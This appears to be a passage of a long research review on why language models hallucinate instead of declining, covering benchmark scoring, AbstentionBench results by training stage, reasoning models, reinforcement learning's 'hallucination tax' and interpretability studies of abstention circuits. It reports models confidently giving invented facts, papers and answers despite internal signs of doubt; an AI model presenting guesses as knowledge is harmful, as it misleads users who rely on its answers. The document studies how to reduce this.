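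The survey shows what the benchmarks reward, but not how much those rewards have shaped the models. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample to their influence, since OpenAI released it even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on the standard test. OpenAI's published rules for its models also rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one. Benchmarks that reward guessing put pressure on developers, but developers can resist it.

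### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose giving the model each benchmark's scoring rules for errors and refusals, which they call an "open rubric". To test the idea, they used a simple method of reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers each question twice and then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it declines. They ran this test on four leading models in February 2026, again using the SimpleQA questions.

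| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

(The shares of wrong answers are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by a point.)

The check removed many errors from every model, but it also withheld some correct answers. For GPT-5, it withheld about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would see a drop from 49% to 42% and might leave the check out.

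The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. The table shows the average score per question, with and without the check.

| Model | No penalty | No penalty, with check | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 1, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

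The check now helped every model, even with no penalty. In that case, declining was pointless because errors carried no penalty, so the model instead chose the better of its two answers. The small gains in the no-penalty column come from this second attempt, not from abstaining. The result still shows that a developer can keep a method for reducing errors without losing accuracy, as long as the system can determine when to guess.

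Stating the rule also changed the models' behavior without the check. GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt mentioned the penalty, and in all but one case, models declined more as the stated threshold rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

This experiment involved no training, so it does not show that training with open rubrics would teach appropriate refusal. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a related approach that fine-tunes a model to meet a level of accuracy stated in the prompt, such as the percentage of claims that should be correct, and measures how many facts the model still provides.

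Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. An ordinary benchmark question, with no scoring rule attached, is closer to what a chatbot receives. A model that declines well when told the confidence threshold still has to work out the threshold itself when nobody gives one.

The right penalty also depends on the situation. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm, but inventing the weight limit of a lift could be dangerous, especially if the guess is too high. Anthropic has used a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, so on every question a model gains on average by answering only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than no penalty, but not right for every use. Scoring every response as right, wrong or declined also leaves no category for a useful reply such as "I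 would guess…".

Even with the right penalty, the rule works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right. If the stated penalty is 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, so a model that is 95% sure of a wrong birthday will still give it.

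## Which stages of training improve refusal, and which make it worse?

Of the training stages, preference training most clearly improves refusal, and fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning most clearly harms it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has mixed effects. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) seems to harm refusal slightly at the end of a broad training recipe, but it can almost eliminate refusal when a model trains only on solvable maths problems. Much of the evidence comes from AbstentionBench, in which Kirichenko and colleagues put the same questions to copies of a model saved after each training stage.

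### How AbstentionBench works

Kirichenko and colleagues selected 17 datasets from a shortlist of 82, keeping those in which at least some questions call for abstention. They made three more by taking problems from the maths and science tests GSM8K, GPQA and MMLU and deleting everything before the final question. One of the resulting problems is just "Where did they meet, and where is the chain heading?" followed by four options about parts of a cell.

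The 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They cover six scenarios. Some questions have unknown answers, false premises, missing details or answers that may have changed since training. Others depend on personal opinion or experience, or leave the user's intention unclear, as when someone asks when "we" last missed a basketball tournament without naming a team.

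The benchmark does not include answerable questions about facts that a particular model never learned, such as Kalai's birthday. Its results therefore show how well models recognise flawed questions, which is only part of appropriate refusal.

A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each response was an abstention. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time and missed 17% of the responses that people had labelled as abstentions. It was also told whether the question called for abstention, which could have biased its judgments. Since the same model judged every response, comparisons between the tested models are more reliable than their absolute scores.

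Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on medical questions that left out the patient's details. Models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so their main failure was answering when they should have abstained.

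### One model family, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI built its Tülu 3 models on Meta's Llama 3.1 and published a copy after each training stage: SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and RLVR. The table also includes Meta's own chat models, which started from the same base models but went through repeated rounds of SFT and DPO.

| Model | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention recall, 8B | Accuracy, 70B | Abstention recall, 70B |
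|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 42% | 44% | 50% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 65% | 43% | 70% | 57% |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 74% | 53% | 79% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 75% | 51% | 79% | 66% |
| Meta's chat model | 70% | 66% | 74% | 64% |

(Accuracy covers answerable questions only. All figures are averages across datasets.)

In the smaller model, SFT raised accuracy by 23 points but left average abstention recall about the same. Recall rose in most scenarios but fell sharply where the context lacked a necessary detail, a scenario that accounts for 12 of the benchmark's 30 datasets and subsets. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data contained few prompts with missing context. If so, the model mostly trained on problems that supplied everything it needed, and learned to solve whatever it was given. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model's default response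 to unfamiliar questions depends on how its training examples handle such questions.

Some of the improvement in the other scenarios probably came from training the model directly on when to decline, rather than as a by-product of training on good answers. Tülu's training data include the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and AbstentionBench tests models on other questions from CoCoNot.

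DPO added 10 points at both sizes, the most consistent gain of any stage. It learns directly from pairs of responses, without a separate reward model, and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. A response that points out a false premise can also be preferred without any hedging. However, DPO followed SFT on data that included CoCoNot, so the experiment does not show that every set of preferences would have the same effect.

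RLVR then lowered average recall by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. Tülu's version rewarded the model for correct maths answers and for following instructions that a program could check. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such clear-cut rewards make a model worse at handling uncertainty. Changes this small could partly be noise, although recall fell in both models. The choice of recipe mattered much more. Meta's 8B chat model declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, while the finished Tülu model built on the same base declined 51%.

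### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

A reasoning model is trained to write out a long series of steps before its final answer. To isolate the effect of this training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the chat models they were built from.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
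| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Recall fell by 20 percentage points in one pair and 28 in the other. The paper reports the average as a 24% drop, but this is in percentage points, and the loss as a share of the original recall is closer to a third. The reasoning models also abstained less on maths and science, the subjects they had trained for. Asked where "they" met, s1.1 wrote in its reasoning that the question was unclear, but still answered "ribosome to the proteasome".

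Part of the loss may come from how the researchers ran the test. They cut off the reasoning after 4,096 tokens and added a cue such as "Final Answer:" to make the model finish. Such a cue might discourage the model from explaining what is missing.

The comparison also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, because developers made both reasoning models by fine-tuning a chat model on reasoning written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. The large drop therefore followed a form of SFT whose training examples are long solutions that usually end in an answer.

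Distillation can also lower a model's factual accuracy. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning versions on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Accuracy rose in all four models that had gone through SFT on reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, compared with 23.8% for the company's non-reasoning V3 model. But average accuracy fell in all five models trained by SFT alone. The distilled Llama 70B model that performed badly on AbstentionBench scored 16.9% on SimpleQA, down from 21.9%. Models trained by reinforcement learning without SFT mostly lost accuracy as well.

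Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a sign of more hallucination, although they did not separate wrong answers from refusals. Other researchers disagree about the effect of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) found much more hallucination on three benchmarks after large-scale training with either reinforcement learning or long reasoning examples. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, treats the question as unsettled.

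A reasoning model can abstain nearly as often as an ordinary one when it should. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 66% on AbstentionBench, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and its accuracy was higher. But nobody outside OpenAI can compare o1 with the model it was built from, so we can't rule out that reasoning training lowered its recall.

### What happens when reinforcement learning covers only solvable problems?

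RLVR had a far larger effect in an experiment with narrower training problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. Every prompt ended with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. In the standard version, every problem had a solution and only a correct answer earned a reward, so a refusal earned no more than a wrong guess.

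After reinforcement learning, the models declined far fewer unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on maths word problems with missing or contradictory information fell from 30% to 8%. Some other refusal rates fell by more than 80% of their original value. Shi and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax".

To reverse it, they had OpenAI's o3-mini turn solvable problems into unanswerable ones, for example by deleting a key number or making a condition vague. In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive integers, and the solver must work out which. The altered version no longer says that the list starts at 1, so many answers are possible. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the changes and judged 87% of them valid.

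They then replaced 10% of the training problems with these altered ones and rewarded "I don't know" as the only correct response to them.

| Model | Declined unanswerable maths, standard training | Declined unanswerable maths, 10% altered | Declined unanswerable factual questions, standard training | Declined unanswerable factual questions, 10% altered | Maths accuracy, standard training | Maths accuracy, 10% altered |
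|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 53% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 49% | 47% |

(Maths accuracy is the unweighted average of five tests.)

In three of the four models, a small share of unanswerable problems was enough to restore refusal, but it lowered maths accuracy by 2 or 3 points. The smallest model's refusal rate barely rose until the share reached 30%. Larger shares lowered accuracy further. When half of the problems were unanswerable, the Llama model's average accuracy fell from about 36% to 25%.

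Shi and colleagues' experiment provides strong evidence that refusal depends on what the reward covers, but much weaker evidence that the repaired models declined the right factual questions. The factual test contained only unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, and every test with answerable questions was in maths. Because the effect carried over from maths to these factual questions, Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their own knowledge. But a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything other than a well-formed maths problem would also have scored close to 100%.

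Several things probably explain why this result differs from Tülu's loss of one or two points. Tülu's RLVR came after training on data that included refusals, and it also rewarded following instructions. Shi and colleagues trained on maths alone and offered "I don't know" in every prompt, so the models repeatedly practised with an option that never earned a reward. They also counted a refusal only if the model wrote that phrase in the required format, while the judge on AbstentionBench accepted any reply that expressed doubt or asked for clarification.

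### More reasoning on the same question

A developer can also limit or extend a model's reasoning after training. Kirichenko and colleagues interrupted s1.1 after at most 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens and forced an answer. As the limit rose, accuracy improved, but abstention recall stayed flat on grade-school maths problems with their context removed and fell on another set of flawed maths problems. The distilled DeepSeek model followed a similar pattern on science and harder maths. On the easier problems, it often stopped on its own before 512 tokens, so raising the limit made little difference.

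OpenAI's o1 has a setting for reasoning effort instead of a token limit, and the results were mixed.

| Reasoning effort | Science (GPQA) | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63% | 96% | 71% |
| Medium | 78% | 95% | 70% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 68% |

(The figures are abstention recall on versions of each test with the context removed.)

On the science questions, o1 did best by a wide margin at medium reasoning effort, and on the two maths sets effort made little difference. More reasoning therefore did not steadily reduce abstention in o1, whereas it did in s1.1 on one of the maths sets.

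Many newer models can answer with or without written reasoning, using the same parameters, which allows a cleaner comparison. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 13 such models on questions about items added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025. When the models had no documents to consult, turning reasoning on significantly lowered correct abstention in eight of the 13, by an average of 14 points, and significantly raised it in none. When they could consult older pages from the game's wiki, the effect varied by model.

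Many of the lost abstentions became false corrections. Asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, a Qwen3 model with reasoning turned on replied that no such item exists, so it would provide 0 points. The item gives 4 points, but the game added it after the date of the wiki pages. Thakur and colleagues do not count such a denial as an abstention, because the model has no grounds for it. Under a more lenient rule that counts denials as abstentions, their finding about how much harm reasoning does changes.

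More reasoning also reduced abstention in two tests from other fields. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), turning on reasoning in Qwen models slightly lowered abstention on medical questions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) gave models photographs and instructions that a robot could not properly carry out, such as handing over the user's favourite drink when several drinks are on the table. Higher reasoning effort reduced abstention in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 family. The models often picked a target and wrote a detailed plan instead of asking which one the user meant.

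### Reasoning training in newer models

Reasoning training also reduces abstention in models released after AbstentionBench. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning and ordinary versions of six models, including Qwen3 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B. They used 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 maths problems from QuestBench, where the unanswerable versions lack one necessary value.

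The reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. As a group, the ordinary models were better at declining, mainly because of four of the six. All the reasoning models also recognised unanswerable questions less reliably than the people who took a shorter version of the test.

Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the wider gap to reasoning training. Such training usually also raises accuracy on answerable questions, which could account for part of the increase, so the change in the gap may overstate the loss of abstention. The prompt said that information might be missing and told the models to abstain if it was, so unclear instructions don't explain the reasoning models' failures to abstain.

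### Larger models

Size made almost no difference to abstention recall among Meta's chat models, which was 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Thakur and colleagues found that larger models answered more questions correctly in a set of 20 more recent open models, but size had no significant association with abstention. Size also made little difference in the GPT 5.4 family on the robot instructions.

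Other comparisons within a single model family show a clear benefit from larger size. The finished 70-billion-parameter Tülu model had a recall of 66%, compared with 51% for the 8-billion one, although both went through the same training stages. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on the altered competition problems from the hallucination tax study and invited them to say "I don't know". DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models declined 21% of the problems at 7 billion parameters and 37% at 14 billion. The Qwen3 models declined 47% at 8 billion and 54% at 14 billion.

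A larger model can be better at declining under some training recipes, but size does not make up for a recipe that discourages declining. Meta's 8B chat model had the same abstention recall as the fully trained Tülu model, which is almost nine times its size.

### A case where reasoning helps

Reasoning can make a model better at estimating whether its answer is right. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. Each model answered questions and then rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure used.

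Better accuracy does not fully explain the improvement in calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 32B and a reasoning model from the same family, distilled from DeepSeek R1, had almost the same accuracy, 72% and 73%. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 13 points for Qwen 2.5 32B and 4 for the reasoning model. Qwen 2.5 32B put more than 80% of its answers in the two highest confidence levels.

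Yet Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest abstention recall of any model on AbstentionBench, so a model can be good at declining flawed questions and still be badly overconfident about trivia. The tests also differ in that Yoon and colleagues required a confidence estimate, while AbstentionBench left it to the model whether to abstain when uncertain. The model's reasoning often contains doubts that its final answer omits. A developer would still have to set a threshold to turn the better confidence estimates into refusals.

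### How much can a prompt change?

Some of the low scores reflect models' default behavior, and instructions alone can raise them. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (instructions a developer places before the user's question) that told the model to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or made a false assumption. Recall rose in both ordinary and reasoning models, without a significant increase in mistaken abstentions. They still doubt that a prompt can fix what they see as an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty.

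The effect was much larger on the robot instructions. A prompt that presented abstaining as a valid option raised GPT 5.4 Mini's abstention rate from 15.4% to 88.3%. But every instruction in that test called for abstention, so Yeke and colleagues could not measure how often the same prompt would lead a robot to refuse feasible tasks.

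## If a model carries signs that it cannot answer, why does it answer anyway?

A model can answer despite internal signs that it should decline, because the parts of the network that promote answering outweigh the parts that promote declining. In other errors, the model's internal state looks much the same as when it recalls a real fact, so it has little sign that it should decline. A developer can make a model act on signs it already carries, but to find the other errors, the developer has to check the model's answers against an outside source, such as a search engine.

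The reasoning text of reasoning models often includes doubts that their final answers omit. Most signs that a model cannot answer, however, are in the numbers the network computes before it writes anything.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for every token, called activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and lists of 2,560 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in space and look for a direction that separates questions the model should decline from questions it should answer. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

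*d* = average of *a* over questions to decline − average of *a* over questions to answer

Here *a* is usually the list of activations at the last token of the question. Another method is to train a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results.

A probe may detect something that has no effect on the model's output. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model runs:

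*a*′ = *a* + *m* × *d*

If a positive *m* makes the model decline more questions and a negative *m* makes it decline fewer, the direction influences the decision. Researchers call this intervention steering.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

One internal sign tracks whether a name is familiar to the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Google's open Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. One direction was active on known names of all four types, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another was active on unknown names, such as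 "Turquoise Submarine".

Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The unmodified model declined when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but strengthening the "known" direction made it invent an answer.

Both directions were already present in the base model, before any chat training. Pretraining had therefore produced a sign of unfamiliarity, and fine-tuning seems to have connected it to refusal. The "unknown" direction also made later layers attend less to the name, which disrupts the step that normally retrieves facts about it. The steering was strong, at about twice the size of the activations, and its effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

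*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features (directions with a recognisable meaning) was active by default, and features for familiar names and topics switched them off. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered basketball, but it said it could find no record of Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

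The default depended on the chat format. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the same model continued with pickleball.

This mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact it is asked for. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised his name, and they held back the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features enough, the model declined. It declined without any intervention when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study.

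Recognising a name is a useful but unreliable sign of knowing a particular fact about the person. Relying on name recognition could also explain why a model invents a birthday for Adam Kalai, whose name appears on many papers, although Lindsey and colleagues did not test that question or DeepSeek's model.

Their evidence comes from selected examples, and they estimate that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions had to be strong, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The mechanism they found is therefore only part of the explanation.

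### Errors that look like knowledge

Some false answers come from real associations. Barack Obama lived and worked in Chicago for years, so a model may say he was born there. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations reveal this kind of error.

The researchers gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual sentences to complete, and it got 8,787 wrong. They then blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the predictions for a wrong answer changed more than those for the average correct answer, the researchers classed the error as associated with the name. This applied to 1,406 errors, or 16%. The rest depended less on the name and were closer to blind guesses.

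The table shows how well five signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Signal | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
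| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Fine-tuning had the same problem. A copy of the model trained to decline non-associated errors declined 82% of new ones but only 28% of associated errors. It declined questions that the original model had answered correctly at about the same rate, 29.5%. Training on associated errors instead raised their refusal rate only to 33%.

Associated errors also make up a larger share of errors on subjects that people look up often. They accounted for about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, and 29% on the most popular. A detector that performs well on obscure subjects could therefore miss many of the errors that users encounter.

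The sorting method somewhat exaggerates the resemblance because it selects errors that depend on the name as heavily as correct answers do. However, activations at the name, which played no part in the sorting, were also much less useful for associated errors. The best score of 0.69 is above chance, so there is still a weak sign.

### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Models also fail to decline when the sign is much clearer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans towards answering before it writes its first word. At that point, the model has given every possible next token a score, called a logit. They defined the margin for a question *x* as

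Δ(*x*) = highest logit of any answering token − highest logit of any abstaining token

They found the abstaining tokens by collecting the first tokens of the models' own refusals on separate unanswerable questions, such as replies that begin "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". Every other token counts as an answering token. A margin of zero or more means the model leans towards answering.

A gap of Δ between two logits makes one token *e*^Δ times as likely as the other. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B's top answering token had a logit 3.25 higher than its top abstaining token. This margin made the answering token about 26 times as likely, and the model answered. Across all the models, the sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

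Nguyen and colleagues tested ten chat models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The unanswerable questions had no definitive answer, came with a passage that did not contain the answer, or needed several documents, one of which was missing.

The margin usually separated these unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.811, so an answerable question had a higher margin than an unanswerable one about 81% of the time. The AUROC ranged from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and datasets. Yet on average 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

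### A late and weak correction

To find out where the margin comes from, Nguyen and colleagues split it into a sum:

Δ(*x*) = κ(*x*) + *v*₁(*x*) + *v*₂(*x*) + … + *v*_K(*x*)

Each *v* is the contribution of one network component, and κ collects a few remaining terms. A component is either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. A positive contribution favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining.

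They then gave each component a gate, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies its output. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They repeated this adjustment twice, once with added pressure to close every gate and once with added pressure to open every gate. They labelled components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close as promoting commitment, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open as promoting abstention. The remaining gates closed in the first of these runs and opened in the second.

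The labelled components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which was small in every model, with a median of 5.2% of all components. Components that promote commitment tended to be in earlier layers. Even on questions that the model went on to decline, contributions favoured answering for about the first 80% of the network's depth, and later layers then lowered the margin sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the depth, and the later drop was too small to bring it below zero.

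Nguyen and colleagues tested the circuit by amplifying its components. When they multiplied the output of the commitment components by ten or more, the model almost never refused answerable questions. But it still leaned toward answering many unanswerable questions even when they multiplied the output of the abstention components by 1,000.

Removing components gave a less clear result. Removing the abstention components flipped more decisions towards answering than towards abstaining, as expected, but reduced the AUROC by only 0.03. These components therefore lower the margin but do little to separate the two kinds of question. Removing the commitment components reduced the AUROC by 0.17 and also flipped decisions mostly towards answering. The commitment components therefore also help separate the questions a model should decline from those it should answer, so a strong push followed by a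 weak correction is only a rough description of the process.

### What a small decision rule adds

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to decide whether the language model should answer, based on the contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components. The table compares the network's results with those of three alternatives, averaged over the ten models and three datasets.

| Basis for the decision | Correct decisions |
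|---|---|
| Sign of the margin | 69.2% |
| Components chosen at random outside the circuit | 69.4% |
| Full activations at selected tokens (HaMI, an earlier detector) | 79.2% |
| Circuit components | 81.4% |

The rule improved on the model's own decisions by 12.2 points. The individual contributions therefore carry information that is lost when the network adds them together. But HaMI came within about two points of the rule without locating any circuit, so a developer may be able to get most of the benefit without knowing the circuit.

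Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. The share of these that the models wrongly leaned towards declining fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Judging by the accuracy figures, the share of unanswerable questions that they leaned towards answering fell only from about 30% to about 25%. A stricter threshold would catch more unanswerable questions but withhold more good answers. The researchers set the threshold using a sample of labelled questions, which gives no formal guarantee about new ones.

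The rule also worked on two datasets it had not been trained on, where its decisions were correct an average of 6.9 points more often than those based on the margin. The models tested included some with 27 and 35 billion parameters, which are still small compared with leading commercial systems.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. Their evidence supports this for unanswerable questions, but they did not study wrong answers to questions that have an answer. A prompt can reveal that a question is unanswerable, but not whether a given model has learned Adam Kalai's birthday. Cheang and colleagues' results suggest that the internal sign could be much weaker for some questions that have an answer the model hasn't learned.

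### Noticing the flaw and carrying on

Reasoning models have more time to detect a flaw in a problem because they write out many steps before answering. Liu and colleagues gave five reasoning models the altered competition problems, with the option of answering "I don't know", and looked for signs that the models had detected the flaws.

The models failed in two ways. Some made up the missing information, as when one added a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. Others repeated the same reasoning until they ran out of tokens, even after identifying what was missing, such as the definition of an operation used in the problem.

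Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular cases, the model could correctly say "I don't know" at some point. It could often explain the flaw too, but the researchers had asked why the problem was unanswerable, which revealed that it had a flaw. Linear probes provide better evidence because they don't give the model that hint. By the end of the reasoning, most probes distinguished answerable from unanswerable problems with more than 80% accuracy.

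The models had also given "I don't know" a lower probability at these interruptions when they failed to decline than when they declined. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models recognised the flaw but lacked the confidence to act on it.

They then used the probe as a monitor. When the probe indicated that a problem was probably unanswerable, the system inserted an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if anything necessary was missing. The system could also end the reasoning early. The table shows results for three of the models.

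| Model | Declined | Made up an answer | Reached no conclusion | Accuracy on answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 17% | 28% | 55% | 62% |
| … with monitor | 61% | 16% | 23% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21% | 25% | 54% | 70% |
| … with monitor | 74% | 15% | 11% | 67% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47% | 17% | 36% | 61% |
| … with monitor | 75% | 12% | 12% | 62% |

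(The first three columns of figures cover unanswerable problems.)

Refusals rose sharply with little loss of accuracy, so the models could act on the sign when something prompted them to. But most of the additional refusals replaced endless reasoning rather than false answers. Ending the reasoning early without the instruction raised the share of false answers, from 28% to 33% in the Llama model. The experiment also trained and tested the probe on the same kind of altered maths problem, so it does not show that the monitor would catch a false date or an invented paper.

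### Do different kinds of refusal share a mechanism?

Models decline for different reasons, but the internal mechanisms partly overlap. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared abstention when a question is ambiguous, when the model lacks the knowledge to answer and when answering would be unsafe. They built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether there was a reason to decline. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because several films share the title, while the same question about the 2006 film is clear. For missing knowledge, they replaced real names with invented ones, such as "Starlight Reverie" for a novel.

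Three directions computed from 64 pairs of each kind were used to steer Qwen3-4B, with further tests on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In Qwen's middle layers, adding a direction increased abstention of the matching kind unless it was already at 100%, and subtracting it reduced abstention. Random directions had no clear effect. When asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the unmodified model confidently answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it asked which bill the user meant.

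Steering one kind of abstention could affect another. The missing-knowledge and safety directions each changed all three kinds, while the ambiguity direction changed abstention for missing knowledge but not for safety. In one case, subtracting the safety direction made the model invent an actress, Emily Lacey, for a film character it had said it did not recall. A developer who weakens safety refusals to make a model more helpful might therefore also make it fabricate more.

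Studies differ on how much the directions overlap, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Itai and colleagues found similarities of only 0.09 to 0.19 for the directions with the strongest effects, though random directions would give about 0.02 or less. Son and colleagues found similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 in six models between the directions for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety.

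The difference probably comes partly from the methods used. Son and colleagues matched the topic and wording across both kinds of refusal and kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended. The directions they found may therefore capture the act of refusing as well as the reason for it. They also compared directions at the layer where the two were most alike, while Itai and colleagues chose the layers where steering worked best.

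Son and colleagues also found that the overlap was lopsided. A classifier trained to recognise prompts that call for a safety refusal was right 80–86% of the time on prompts about missing knowledge. One trained on missing-knowledge prompts was right only 58–63% of the time on safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that safety refusals rely more on a general signal to refuse, while refusals from ignorance also depend on a later assessment of whether the model can answer.

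In the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, activations for real and invented names separated clearly, but those for clear and ambiguous questions did not. A detector trained on invented names might therefore miss a question that leaves out a necessary detail, such as one that asks for a dog's prednisone dose without giving the dog's weight.

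## Does training a model directly to say "I don't know" solve the problem?

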